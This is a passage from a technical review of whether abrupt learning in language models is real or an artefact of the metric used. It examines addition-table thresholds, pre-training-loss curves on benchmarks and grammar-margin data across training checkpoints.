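The threshold arises because an entry can be worked out only if a chain of known entries links its row to its column. When few entries are known, the chains are short and isolated. Once more than about *n* entries are known, most rows and columns begin to join into one network, and most of the table can be worked out from it. The figures below are approximate calculations for a 100 by 100 table (10,000 entries) with the known entries chosen at random.

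| Known entries | Share of the table that follows | Chance that the whole table follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | a few per cent | 0% |
| 200 | 64% | 0% |
| 400 | 96% | 3% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The last column lags because every row and column must contain at least one known entry. If the known entries are chosen at random, this takes roughly *n* ln *n* of them, somewhat more than the threshold Lee and colleagues give, which is proportional to *n*.

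They compared a table-filling algorithm with their small transformer on two-digit addition, which corresponds to a table of this size. Both became almost perfect at about 1,500 examples, which is more than the calculation above requires. However, the algorithm as they describe it fills each gap so that a two-by-two block has a determinant of zero, which is correct for tables of rank 1 but not for sums. From the entries 2, 3 and 3, it would give 4.5 instead of 4. It is therefore unclear how much the close match at 1,500 means.

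The comparison also fails as an account of how the transformer adds, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. If a number never appears in training, its row and column in the table are empty and nothing can fill them. Yet when they left 500 numbers out of the training data for three-digit addition, the model with reversed output still scored 100% on the test, including on questions that used the missing numbers. The transformer receives each number as digits, so what it learns from one number carries over to others, whereas a table treats each number as an unrelated label. Leaving every 5 out of the units place did more harm, lowering accuracy on sums with a 5 there to about 90%.

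"Abrupt" here means abrupt as the amount of training data increases, and each point on the curve is a separately trained model. There is a strong case for the metric explanation here, because the accuracy curves count only whole answers, and accuracy on single digits might rise much more gradually. The table-filling curve is even stricter, since it counts a success only if the entire table is right. In the calculation above, 400 known entries determine 96% of the table, but the chance of complete success is only 3%. The fraction of the table determined stays near zero until about 100 entries are known, so it has a real threshold, but it then rises steadily instead of jumping.

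### Pre-training loss as the horizontal axis

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted performance on twelve benchmarks against pre-training loss, the average loss on the general text a language model learns from. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually.

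For the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, for which lower is better. The probability began to improve at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score fell earlier, but they argue that this early fall isn't progress on the questions. If the four answers are equally common, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only scores below 0.75 are better than guessing.

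Du and colleagues make the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth Brier curves. They calculate that only the largest model in those curves beat guessing, so the smaller models' gains didn't show that those models could do the tasks. This calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from the values.

"Abrupt" here describes a bend in the curve at a pre-training loss of 2.2, rather than a jump. Pre-training loss, the horizontal axis, falls with both longer training and larger models. The 2025 paper *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* reports a similar pattern on a synthetic task in which small transformers must recall a sequence seen earlier. Larger models learned the task after fewer examples, but most sizes learned it at about the same loss.

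A defender of the metric explanation can point out that Du and colleagues didn't use a continuous metric on the mathematics problems, where exact match is most likely to hide progress. A flat line at chance can also hide small real gains. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions, sampling error alone would make an improvement of about 0.4 percentage points hard to see.

### Grammar skills at different checkpoints

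Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, studied how small language models learn grammar in their first 2,000 training steps. Their test pairs a correct sentence with an almost identical incorrect one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". Besides accuracy, they measured the margin

*m* = ln *P*(correct sentence) − ln *P*(incorrect sentence),

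which is positive when the model prefers the correct sentence. The table gives the average margin for three of their five skills.

| Training step | "this sketch", not "this sketches" | "Paula references", not "Paula reference" | "There is soon to be", not "There is willing to be" | Training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | −2.34 | −0.26 | +1.73 | 6.78 |
| 300 | −1.61 | +0.21 | +0.99 | 6.12 |
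| 400 | −0.82 | +0.60 | +1.21 | 5.59 |
| 500 | +0.23 | +1.16 | +1.65 | 5.44 |
| 600 | +0.57 | +1.89 | +1.77 | 4.91 |
| 2,000 | +3.12 | +2.63 | +4.03 | 4.00 |

The margin for "Paula references" becomes positive by step 300, and the margin for "this sketch" only by step 500. The margin for "There is soon to be" is positive throughout this period, but more than half of its total rise comes after step 600. None of these differences are visible in the training loss, which falls throughout.

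As with the digit curves, the axis is training steps and separate skills improve at different times, but the result is much weaker evidence of abrupt learning. Between steps 200 and 500, the margin for "this sketch" rises by 0.7 to 1.1 every 100 steps, while accuracy rises from 17% to 70%. Both changes are spread over several hundred steps, so there is no jump for the metric explanation to account for.

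The choice of skills also favours visible transitions. From 67 sets of sentence pairs, Muckatira and colleagues excluded 19 that the model learned too early and 27 on which it never reached 80% accuracy. Further filters left five. The researchers needed skills whose improvement they could time, so this selection was reasonable, but five skills chosen this way can't show how common such transitions are across grammar.
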